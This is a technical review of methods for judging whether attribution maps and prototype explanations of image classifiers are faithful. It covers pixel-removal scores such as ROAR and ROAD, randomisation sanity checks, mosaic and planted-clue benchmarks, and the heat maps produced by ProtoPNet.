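In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed dealing with out-of-distribution images by training a network on them. In their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), the evaluator first makes a map for every training and test image. The evaluator then replaces the top-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with a fixed value, trains a new network of the same design on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method. The evaluator repeats all this for each percentage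 and each method. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their study because it requires so much computation and because it can score only a method as a whole, not a single map.

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out for a more basic reason. The retrained network can use different evidence from the original, so ROAR measures how informative the pixels are in the data, not necessarily how much the original network relied on them. Suppose the squares on the decoy digits match the label in the test images too, and the original network uses only the top-left one. After the evaluator removes that square, a new network can learn the label from any of the other three. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map, which highlights only the top-left square, gets a bad score.

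The shape of the removed area causes another problem. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and removing it leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can read the class from the position of the hole. They split the information that the altered image *x′* carries about the class *C* into three terms, where *M* is the mask that records which pixels are missing:

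*I*(*x′*; *C*) = *I*(*x′*; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x′*)

The first term on the right measures what the evaluator wants to know, which is how much the surviving pixels reveal about the class beyond what the mask reveals. The second measures how much the mask's shape reveals about the class. The third measures how much more the mask would reveal to someone who already had the altered image. If the fill is a single recognisable colour, anyone can work out the mask from the altered image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

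The leak was large on CIFAR-10. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, the network reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that one can also raise a ROAR score without learning anything about the network. In its smallest example, the label equals pixel 1, and pixel 2 is set by a coin toss. The maps rank pixel 1 first for some models and pixel 2 first for others, so each map carries information about its model. Processing the maps so that pixel 1 always comes first makes them identical, and they no longer carry any information about the model. The average ROAR score still improves, because the pixel that equals the label is now always removed first.

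Blurring has a similar effect on real maps. It uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet in tests on CIFAR-10, house numbers and bird photographs, blurred maps got a better ROAR score than the originals in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because a blurred map removes compact regions, which destroys more of the picture than removing scattered pixels. On the bird photographs, retrained networks were still 71% accurate after losing a random half of the pixels, but only 28% accurate after losing a single random rectangle of the same area.

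Retraining with random masks can avoid the leak through the mask. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes Eval-X, a 2021 proposal that trains a stand-in network on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being masked. Masked images then resemble the stand-in's training data, and the training masks contain no information about the class. But the stand-in still differs from the network that the maps are supposed to explain, so Gevaert and colleagues' objection to ROAR also applies to Eval-X.

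### Filling the gaps less visibly

Rong and colleagues' remedy, remove and debias (ROAD), keeps the original network and makes the missing pixels hard to spot. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, in which each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

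Rong and colleagues tested the new way of filling in removed pixels on CIFAR-10 with eight methods: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes back only positive signals) and three variants of each. With a fixed fill and retraining, the rankings from removing the most relevant pixels first and the least relevant first had a correlation of −0.01. The smoothed version of integrated gradients was the worst of its family in one order and the best in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61, and the smoothed version was the best of its family in both orders. The new fill also made the rankings depend much less on retraining. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore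 dropped retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

Much of the conflict between the two orders therefore seems to have come from the fill. This doesn't show that ROAD finds the most faithful map, since two rankings can agree and both be wrong. At a correlation of 0.61, the rankings also still differ considerably, even among methods as closely related as these eight. Rong and colleagues doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, because a method may be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones. Like ROAR, ROAD also tends to give blurred maps better scores. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

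A convincing fill may also put back the evidence it was supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow. If an image generator then fills the marked region based on the rest of the picture, it will paint more snow, so the classifier's output hardly changes and the map looks unfaithful. Averaging over neighbouring pixels is cruder, but it would also restore most of a smooth white background from whatever was left of it.

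Picard and colleagues argue that the replacement should therefore depend on the network but not on the image. They adapt feature visualisation to generate a picture that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. The last layer's output then comes almost entirely from its constant bias terms. On the ResNet-50, this picture removed information more effectively than the usual replacements and kept the images closer to the training data.

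Picard and colleagues show that the new replacement balances the two aims better, but not that it ranks attribution methods correctly. It is still a compromise, because a photograph containing pieces of a synthetic image is still odd. They acknowledge that the optimisation may fail to find the best image. Each network also needs its own image.

Others have tried to solve the problem by combining scores. The symmetric relevance gain subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, and its inventors found that it ranked methods more consistently across replacements. Picard and colleagues tested it with 12 methods and 10 replacements, including some that remove much more information, and found it about as unstable as either score alone.

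### Seventeen methods and twenty scores

Most of these studies looked at only a few scores. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger benchmark called LATEC. It applies 17 methods and 20 scores to nine datasets of photographs, retinal scans, satellite images, medical volumes and three-dimensional point clouds, with three networks per dataset. It covers 7,560 combinations in total, each scored on 50 inputs. Eleven of the 20 scores measure faithfulness, six measure robustness and three measure complexity.

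Klein and colleagues counted the scores in a category as agreeing on a method if the ranks they gave it were significantly less spread out than random ranks would be. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM that needs no gradients), the image scores agreed in only about 27% of cases. That figure is an average over all three categories, and the complexity scores almost always agreed, so agreement within the other two categories must have been even rarer. For occlusion, the faithfulness scores never agreed better than chance.

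The scores agreed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference images. Agreement can mean that a method consistently ranks near the bottom, as KernelSHAP did by most faithfulness scores, perhaps because the benchmark used only ten masked samples to estimate each map.

Klein and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement varied widely between attribution methods but depended little on the dataset or the network. The table gives two methods' ranks on images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). LRP attention, which works only on transformers, combines relevance propagation with the network's attention weights, which control how much each patch of the image draws on the others.

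| Faithfulness score | Occlusion | LRP attention |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | 16 |
| Region perturbation (removes square patches) | 3 | 1 |
| IROF (removes irregular segments) | 5 | 16 |
| ROAD | 8 | 1 |
| Insertion | 12 | 4 |
| Infidelity | 14 | 6 |
| Deletion | 15 | 6 |
| Pixel flipping | 16 | 1 |

The occlusion results are fairly simple to explain, because a score tends to favour a method that works in a similar way. Occlusion maps came from covering blocks of 50 × 50 pixels, so they show little about which pixels within a block matter. Region perturbation also covers blocks, and it ranked occlusion third. Deletion and pixel flipping remove pixels in much finer steps and ranked it near the bottom. The split over LRP attention is harder to explain, and Klein and colleagues recommend more research on how the scores interact with attention-based maps.

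Klein and colleagues kept only positive attributions, so negative ones, which had helped to reverse the rankings on CIFAR-10, cannot explain the disagreement here. Repairing the scores did not bring the rankings closer together either. ROAD, which was designed to fix the out-of-distribution problem in scores such as deletion, correlated negatively with deletion, insertion and pixel flipping. Either ROAD corrects a serious error in the other scores or it introduces one of its own, and we cannot tell which from correlations between scores.

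Klein and colleagues advise evaluators to use many scores and to report the spread of a method's ranks beside the average. Expected gradients came out best overall, with high average ranks for faithfulness and robustness. The spread is useful as a warning that the scores disagree. The average is more questionable because it depends on which scores are included. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion use similar mechanisms and give similar rankings, so the average effectively counts a method's advantage on one of them three times.

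### Removing a patch without replacing it

With vision transformers, an evaluator can remove part of an image without choosing a replacement value. These networks process an image as separate patches, so blocking the attention to a patch takes it out of the computation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared this attention masking with three ordinary replacements, using a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The table shows deletion areas (lower is better) for random maps and for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which follows attention through the layers and weights it by gradients.

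| Replacement | Random map | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The top two methods differ only slightly and their confidence intervals overlap in every row, so the data don't establish an order between them, although Poolpol and colleagues stress that the order depends on the replacement. The replacement has a much clearer effect on the gap between the best method and a random map. With black patches, the best method is barely better than a random map, probably because the black value lies far outside the normal range and disrupts the network wherever it appears. With attention masking, the gap is 0.176. A bad replacement value can therefore hide the difference between a good map and a meaningless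 one.

The network was only 57% accurate on its 116 test scans, and the ranking might differ on a better classifier. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a map can be faithful to a poor classifier. Attention masking also has no direct equivalent in a convolutional network such as LeNet, whose filters need some value at every position.

The MRI study also found a source of disagreement unrelated to the replacement, namely whether a method makes a separate map for each class. Grad-CAM does, but last-layer attention gives the same map for all classes. Deletion tracks the output for one class, which gives Grad-CAM an advantage. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and last-layer attention 0.407 (lower is better). When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to make the comparison fairer, its score worsened to 0.475, behind last-layer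 attention.

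## Can tests with a known right answer settle which attribution map is faithful?

Comparing pixel-removal scores with one another cannot show which is right, so an evaluator needs a case where some answer is known to be right or wrong. The evaluator can destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes, or build a task or network for which the important pixels are already known.

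### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of the first kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the model parameter randomisation test, the evaluator makes a map with the trained network, replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers, and makes a new map for the same image and class. The evaluator then randomises the other layers too, one at a time from last to first, and compares each new map with the original. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the attributions, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. They used a large ImageNet network and small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

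In their other test, the evaluator shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially and passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's values by Grad-CAM's, also failed. On the network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten 0. Such a map doesn't help debug the network, even if its outlines look convincing.

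Whether integrated gradients and gradient times input pass the randomization test depends on whether the evaluator keeps the signs of the attributions. After several blocks of layers were randomized, a bird was still visible in the maps, and the rank correlation of absolute values with the original maps stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. In images of digits where blank paper is coded as 0, both methods give blank pixels 0 whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape remains in the map even when the network's weights are random.

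### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test conflicted with pixel removal. On three ImageNet networks, they blurred the 30 patches with the highest attributions and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation and LRP had done worse on the randomisation test.

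They found two faults in the randomisation test. The first is in the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two matching patches in maps *A* and *B*, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance averages zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get one of the best possible scores. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient maps get part of this advantage.

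The second fault is that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. The network then computes *g*(*φ*(*x*)), where *φ* is the trained lower part and *g* the random upper part. If *φ* ignores a pixel, the whole network ignores it, and a faithful map should still give it zero. Strong activations in *φ* also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed one neuron through random weights, and every activation in the first group is at least five times as large as any in the second. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the first group raises the neuron's input, the second has at most about a 6% chance of raising it at least as much. In a ResNet, skip connections also copy the signal past a layer, so randomising that layer may barely change the output.

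Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should depend on the model's weights. They would keep the test as a pass-or-fail check but not use it to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their first version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient-based methods then scored worse, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods on a ResNet-18 shrank only from about 0.50 to 0.46, so either noise explains little of the gap or the averaging failed to remove much of the noise.

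The other version drops the comparison of maps. It randomises the whole network and measures how much the complexity ξ of the map rises:

[ ξ(map after) − ξ(map before) ] / ξ(map before), with ξ = −Σ_b *p_b* log *p_b*

Here *p_b* is the share of attributions in bin *b* of a histogram. The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so its map should be less orderly. This is plausible, but a faithful map of a random network need not have a flatter histogram.

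On LeNet with MNIST and on two ImageNet networks, this version and the original ranked ten methods very differently. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient methods. Maps of random numbers ranked lower than before, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) scored slightly worse than they did, which is a poor sign for a ranking of faithfulness. The maps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method passes the yes-or-no check, including guided backpropagation, the best-known failure of 2018.

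The choice of task can also reverse a test's result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determines the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. An ordinary MNIST image contains only a digit, so it is much harder to tell whether a map shows the evidence the network used or just the digit's outline.

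Researchers still use the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the rank correlation of absolute values and takes low similarity as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. Low similarity cannot support that conclusion, because noise would also produce it. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, compared ten scores on aerial and satellite images and found that randomisation and robustness scores were the most stable. Stability is only a modest reason to prefer a score, because a stable score can still consistently reward noise.

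### One picture among four

A mosaic test places several photographs in a grid and asks for a map of one class. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, built 2 × 2 mosaics with two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. Positive attribution should fall on the target photographs and negative attribution on the others. Their scores include

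precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*) and specificity = *TN* / (*TN* + *FP*)

where *TP* and *FP* are the total positive attribution in the right and wrong cells, and *TN* is the total size of the negative attribution in the wrong cells. Precision is the same as the earlier Focus score.

Precision and specificity can differ sharply. A map with 90 units of positive attribution in the right cells, 10 in the wrong ones and no negative attribution has a precision of 90% and a specificity of 0. Something similar happened with B-cos networks, which produce their own maps with very few negative values.

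Each score ranked the methods fairly consistently from one mosaic to the next. With a ResNet-50, Krippendorff's alpha for precision was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on ImageNet as a whole, compared with at most 0.48 in Tomsett and colleagues' pixel-removal study. With VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6. But different mosaic scores usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them. Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP for ImageNet, although the best average specificity on the ResNet-50 was below 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

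They also point out that a map with all its attribution on one pixel of the right cell would score perfectly. A more basic problem is the assumption that the network's evidence lies only in the right cells. Precision was much lower in mosaics of Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs than in mosaics of cats and cars. If the network uses features of both breeds as evidence for a Bernese, a faithful map has to show that evidence in both, which lowers its score.

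In the ordinary grid test used by Rao, Böhle and Schiele in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), any cell can influence any class, so attribution to a cell other than the target's isn't necessarily wrong. In a version called DiFull, they cut the network's connections so that each cell has its own classifier, which makes such attribution certainly wrong. They acknowledge that typical networks don't look like this, and offer a compromise, DiPart, that only partially separates the cells. DiFull can expose a method that assigns attribution to a disconnected cell, but it can't show which pixels inside the right cell matter. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), the extended study, adds that methods performed consistently on most inputs but deviated considerably in their best and worst cases.

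Any test that checks location also needs images with enough area outside the target class for a map to highlight the wrong place. Klotz and colleagues found localisation scores unreliable for classes that cover much of the image, such as farmland seen from above.

### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) went beyond location and tried to establish how much each part of an object matters. They rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings drawn from 2,592 possible combinations. An evaluator can render the same bird without its beak, so they don't have to choose pixel values to fill the gap. To keep such birds within the training distribution, Hesse and colleagues removed random parts from half of the training images and accepted every species that matched the remaining parts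 as a correct answer.

One of their tests removes each part in turn, records how far the logit falls, and correlates these drops with the attribution the map gives each part. The published score rescales the correlation so that 0.5 means no correlation. The table converts it back to an ordinary rank correlation, where 0 means none and 1 is perfect. RISE, used here as an attribution method, hides random regions and gives high attribution to those that keep the output high when visible.

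| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

A different method comes first on each network. The order on the ResNet-50 is unreliable, because using more test images changed the figure for integrated gradients by 0.06. But the drop in Grad-CAM's correlation from 0.50 to 0.10 is much too large to dismiss for that reason. A method that does well on one architecture may therefore not do well on another, even with the same birds and the same test.

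Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer here also depends on a simplification, because removing one part at a time treats the parts as if they contributed separately. With so few of the possible combinations in use, the tail and the wings may substitute for each other, as features 3 and 4 did in the four-feature example, and both would then look unimportant. The benchmark effectively checks whether a map agrees with occlusion at the level of parts. It avoids strange-looking images, which is a real improvement, but a Shapley map could disagree with it without being wrong.

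Hesse and colleagues also measured completeness and whether maps for different classes highlight different parts. Of the methods that work on all three networks, integrated gradients did best across those networks when all three qualities were averaged. Hesse and colleagues doubt that a single score is enough for a proper comparison.

### Forcing the network to use a clue

A network may not use every clue that a designer puts into its training data. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. Both objects reveal the class, so a designer might count both as the right answer. The trained network was 100% accurate when only the edge object was visible, but 50% accurate, which is chance level, when only the central one was. A test that counted both objects as correct would therefore have given a faithful map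 a lower score, much as ROAR could with the decoy digits.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by making all other clues useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so nothing in the original photographs predicted the label. They then altered every image with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that does much better than 50% on new images must be using the alteration. They trained 100 networks and evaluated the maps of the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy.

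The score is the share of absolute attribution inside the region where the alteration can appear:

share = Σ_{i in region} |*φ_i*| / Σ_{all i} |*φ_i*|

The score should be close to 100% whether or not the image has been altered, since a network can also recognise the negative class from the missing watermark. None of the five methods reached that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69%. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. The maps were often better at marking a watermark that was there than the place where one was missing, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know why an image did not get a positive result.

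Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks through training. As accuracy rises, the network must be relying more on the alteration, so the share should rise too. With SHAP, the share clearly rose for watermarks, but for most other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy.

In a further experiment, the bird itself predicted the label some of the time. If the original label survives with a probability of 0.8, the photograph alone allows at most 80% accuracy, while the alteration allows 100%. Shapley's formula then gives the alteration at least

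½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

of the 0.5 improvement over guessing, or 70% of the credit. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as the photograph became more informative, as it should, but its shares for other alterations did not follow the pattern. This comparison is harder on SHAP than it looks, because SHAP divides up one output for one image, while the calculation divides up accuracy over a whole dataset.

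Random relabelling gives stronger grounds for a right answer than the other benchmarks that use trained networks, but that answer only identifies a region. It does not show which pixels in the region the network uses or how much it relies on each. A map that put all its attribution on one arbitrary pixel of the watermark would score 100%.

### Networks built by hand

The remaining option is to choose the network's weights. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this for small networks that each perform one known operation on a short list of numbers, such as a weighted sum or a logical AND. They also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. The table shows the average squared error of the attributions, so 0 is perfect. In the conflict task, one feature can cancel another. In the interaction task, one feature changes the weight of another.

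| Method | Conflict: hand-built | Conflict: trained | Interaction: hand-built | Interaction: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

On the hand-built networks, Shapley value sampling clearly beats integrated gradients on the conflict task and loses to it on the interaction task. On the trained networks, the two methods are within each other's margin of variation on both tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the conflict result changes because the cancelling feature in their hand-built network pushes a hidden unit to zero, where the gradient vanishes and gradient-based methods assign both features zero attribution. A trained network probably spreads the cancellation over many units,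 so some gradient gets through. The hand-built network therefore has a known answer partly because it is unlike a trained one. The trained networks only approximate the task, so some of the error measured on them may come from attributions that faithfully describe an imperfect network.

Even the hand-built answers depend on a convention. Lee and colleagues derived them by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, so a method that assigns credit by a different rule can have a positive error without being wrong.

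The benchmark is good at finding mistakes in software. In one hand-built classifier, some features cannot affect the result, but the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular library, gave them so much attribution that its error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step applied at the wrong point, and moving the step to the right place reduced the error to zero.

Their image tests use trained networks and have the same uncertainty as the mosaics. The tests pair shapes evenly with textured backgrounds, so that the background does not reveal the class. Three attribution methods put about 95% of the attribution on the shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer. The transformer may use the background or the maps may be wrong, and the test cannot determine which.

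### Do the winners carry over?

The same attribution method can do well on one test and badly on another. Integrated gradients had no error on several of the hand-built networks and did well on FunnyBirds, but its results on mosaics were mostly close to random, and guided backpropagation and LRP beat it when Binder and colleagues replaced patches with blur. SHAP did best at finding planted clues, and Fresz and colleagues recommend it based on their mosaic tests. But KernelSHAP, the version they used, had the largest error on Lee and colleagues' conflict task and ranked near the bottom by most faithfulness scores in Klein and colleagues' comparison. Gradient times input was perfect on the hand-built interactions but almost uncorrelated with the importance of a bird's parts.

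These studies used different networks, images and settings, so differences between the tests don't explain all the reversals. Even so, the results give no reason to expect that the method that does best on one test will do best on the next, or will be the most faithful on a network outside the benchmarks.

Failures on these tests are easier to interpret than passes. If a map stays the same when the network's output has changed completely, or assigns importance to a cell with no connection to the output, something is wrong with the method or the software. Ranking the methods that don't have these faults would require a list of the important pixels, which nobody has for an ordinary trained network. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real analysis, developers train networks that are certain to use a known clue and check that their chosen method finds it. A developer worried about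 hospital watermarks, for example, can plant a watermark and reject a method that misses it. A method that finds the watermark may still miss a subtler clue, such as a slight change in brightness.

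## How is a prototype explanation scored?

Researchers make an attribution map by running a separate procedure on a trained network, and that procedure can misrepresent what the network does. A prototype network computes its prediction from the same comparisons it shows the user, which should remove this risk.

### From image patches to a class score

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder in Li and colleagues' digit network fails to produce realistic prototypes for photographs. The paper's design, ProtoPNet, needs no decoder and compares parts of images instead of whole images. Chen, Li and colleagues trained it on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. Most later part-prototype networks build on ProtoPNet.

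ProtoPNet's convolutional layers turn a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell *z* holds a few hundred numbers, the patch features. The network also stores ten prototypes per class, each a list of numbers of the same length. It measures the squared distance between each prototype *p_j* and each cell, and converts the distance into a similarity that is high when the two are close:

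sim(*z*, *p_j*) = log [ (‖*z* − *p_j*‖² + 1) / (‖*z* − *p_j*‖² + ε) ]

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Only the best-matching cell counts, and the logit of class *c* is a weighted sum of these best matches:

*g_j* = max_z sim(*z*, *p_j*) and *f_c*(*x*) = Σ_j *w_cj* · *g_j*

The weight *w_cj* starts at 1 if prototype *j* belongs to class *c* and at −0.5 if it belongs to another class.

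Training has three stages. The first adjusts the features and prototypes until each training image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class and no patch close to a prototype of another class. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that the prototype can be shown as part of a real picture. The third adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a 4 because it is not a 9".

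Suppose a tiny version has a grid of four cells, two features per cell and ε = 0.0001. It has one prototype for "4", taken from the gap between the uprights, and one for "9", taken from the closed loop.

| Patch | Features | Squared distance to "4" prototype (0.9, 0.1) | Squared distance to "9" prototype (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (0.8, 0.2) | **0.02** | 0.98 |
| Top right | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
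| Bottom left | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.80 | **0.16** |
| Bottom right | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The best matches have similarities of 3.93 for the "4" prototype and 1.98 for the "9" prototype. With the starting weights, the logit for "4" is 3.93 − 0.5 × 1.98 = 2.94 and the logit for "9" is 1.98 − 0.5 × 3.93 = 0.02, which gives "4" a probability of 95%.

On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six underlying networks. Chen and colleagues showed examples of the explanations, such as a woodpecker whose head and wing matched the right prototypes, but did not score their quality.

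### The sum is exact, but the picture may be wrong

Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's designers, gives the best-known argument for such networks in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. A prototype network has no separate explanation, since its prototypes and weighted similarities are "the actual computations of the model".

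This is true of the weighted sum, since the network in the example does compute 2.94 as 3.93 − 0.99. Unlike pixels, which usually interact, the terms contribute independently, so removing one changes the logit by exactly that term, whichever others remain.

A user can't do much with the features (0.8, 0.2) and needs a picture. Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and lay it over the bird as a heat map. To show the prototype, they crop its training image to the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of the map. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the heat map as showing where the most similar patch is and how similar it is. That is right only if each cell depends on the pixels in the same part of the photograph, but in a deep network any cell may depend on the whole image.

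In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) use a 3 × 3 image to prove that the highlighted location can be completely wrong. Their network has two convolutional layers, and each filter has a 1 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The first layer therefore shifts the image one step down and to the right. The second does the same but keeps only every other position, which leaves a 2 × 2 grid. If the image's top-left pixel is 1 and the others are 0, the grid's only active cell is at the bottom right. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image then highlights the bottom-right corner, although the pixel there cannot affect the output.

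The map therefore breaks the rule that a feature without influence gets no attribution. It also breaks completeness, because its values do not add up to the match they are supposed to explain. Wolf and colleagues also object to the logarithm in the similarity formula, since it makes the logit a non-linear function of the distances. This objection matters less, because the logit is still linear in the similarities, which are the numbers on the score sheet. The counterexample is contrived and cannot show how inaccurate the maps of trained networks are.

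For trained networks, Wolf and colleagues propose ProtoPFaith, which drops the logarithm and estimates each pixel's Shapley value for the distance between image and prototype. They compared its maps with ProtoPNet's on birds, dogs and chest X-rays. For each prototype, they started with the training image it came from, where the distance is zero, then replaced pixels with zeros and computed a version of AOPC from the rise in distance. ProtoPFaith scored better in all eight combinations of network and dataset, by factors of about 1,000 to 2.7 million. The largest factor came from an X-ray network that had collapsed to three distinct prototypes.

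Removing the top-ranked pixels in the ordinary maps hardly changed the prototype match, which is a serious problem for maps meant to show where the match is. But the size of the factor means little, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge ratio. The test also favors ProtoPFaith, which scores pixels individually, while ProtoPNet's map ranks broad, smooth regions. Wolf and colleagues don't report results for removing pixels in random order, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from setting scattered pixels to zero.

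ProtoPFaith's maps spread over most of the image, so there is no neat crop to present as "the beak", and Wolf and colleagues admit that the maps are harder to interpret. The original explanation was simple partly because of the way ProtoPNet draws it. Each ProtoPFaith map also took about 90 minutes to compute.

### Changing what lies outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test the highlighted box without blanking any pixels. They find the prototype that best matches a bird photograph and draw a box around the top 10% of its heat map. Then they adjust only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to weaken the match. If the match depended only on the pixels inside the box, these changes would not affect it.

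They measure how far the box moves (1 minus the ratio of the old and new boxes' overlap to their combined area), how much the match weakens, how many more prototypes of other classes now match better, and how much accuracy the network loses. Lower is better for all four measures. The table gives their results for ProtoPNet and three successors. TesNet replaces the distance with a projection onto the prototype, ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

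| Network | Box moves | Match weakens | Prototypes that overtake | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 12.1 |

Even these four closely related measures disagree about which network is worst. ProtoPool's boxes move the most, yet it loses the least accuracy.

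The benchmark searches for the most damaging change, so it shows that the background can influence the match but gives little indication of how much an ordinary background does. It also has a loophole, since a box around the whole photograph would leave no pixels to change and would therefore score perfectly.

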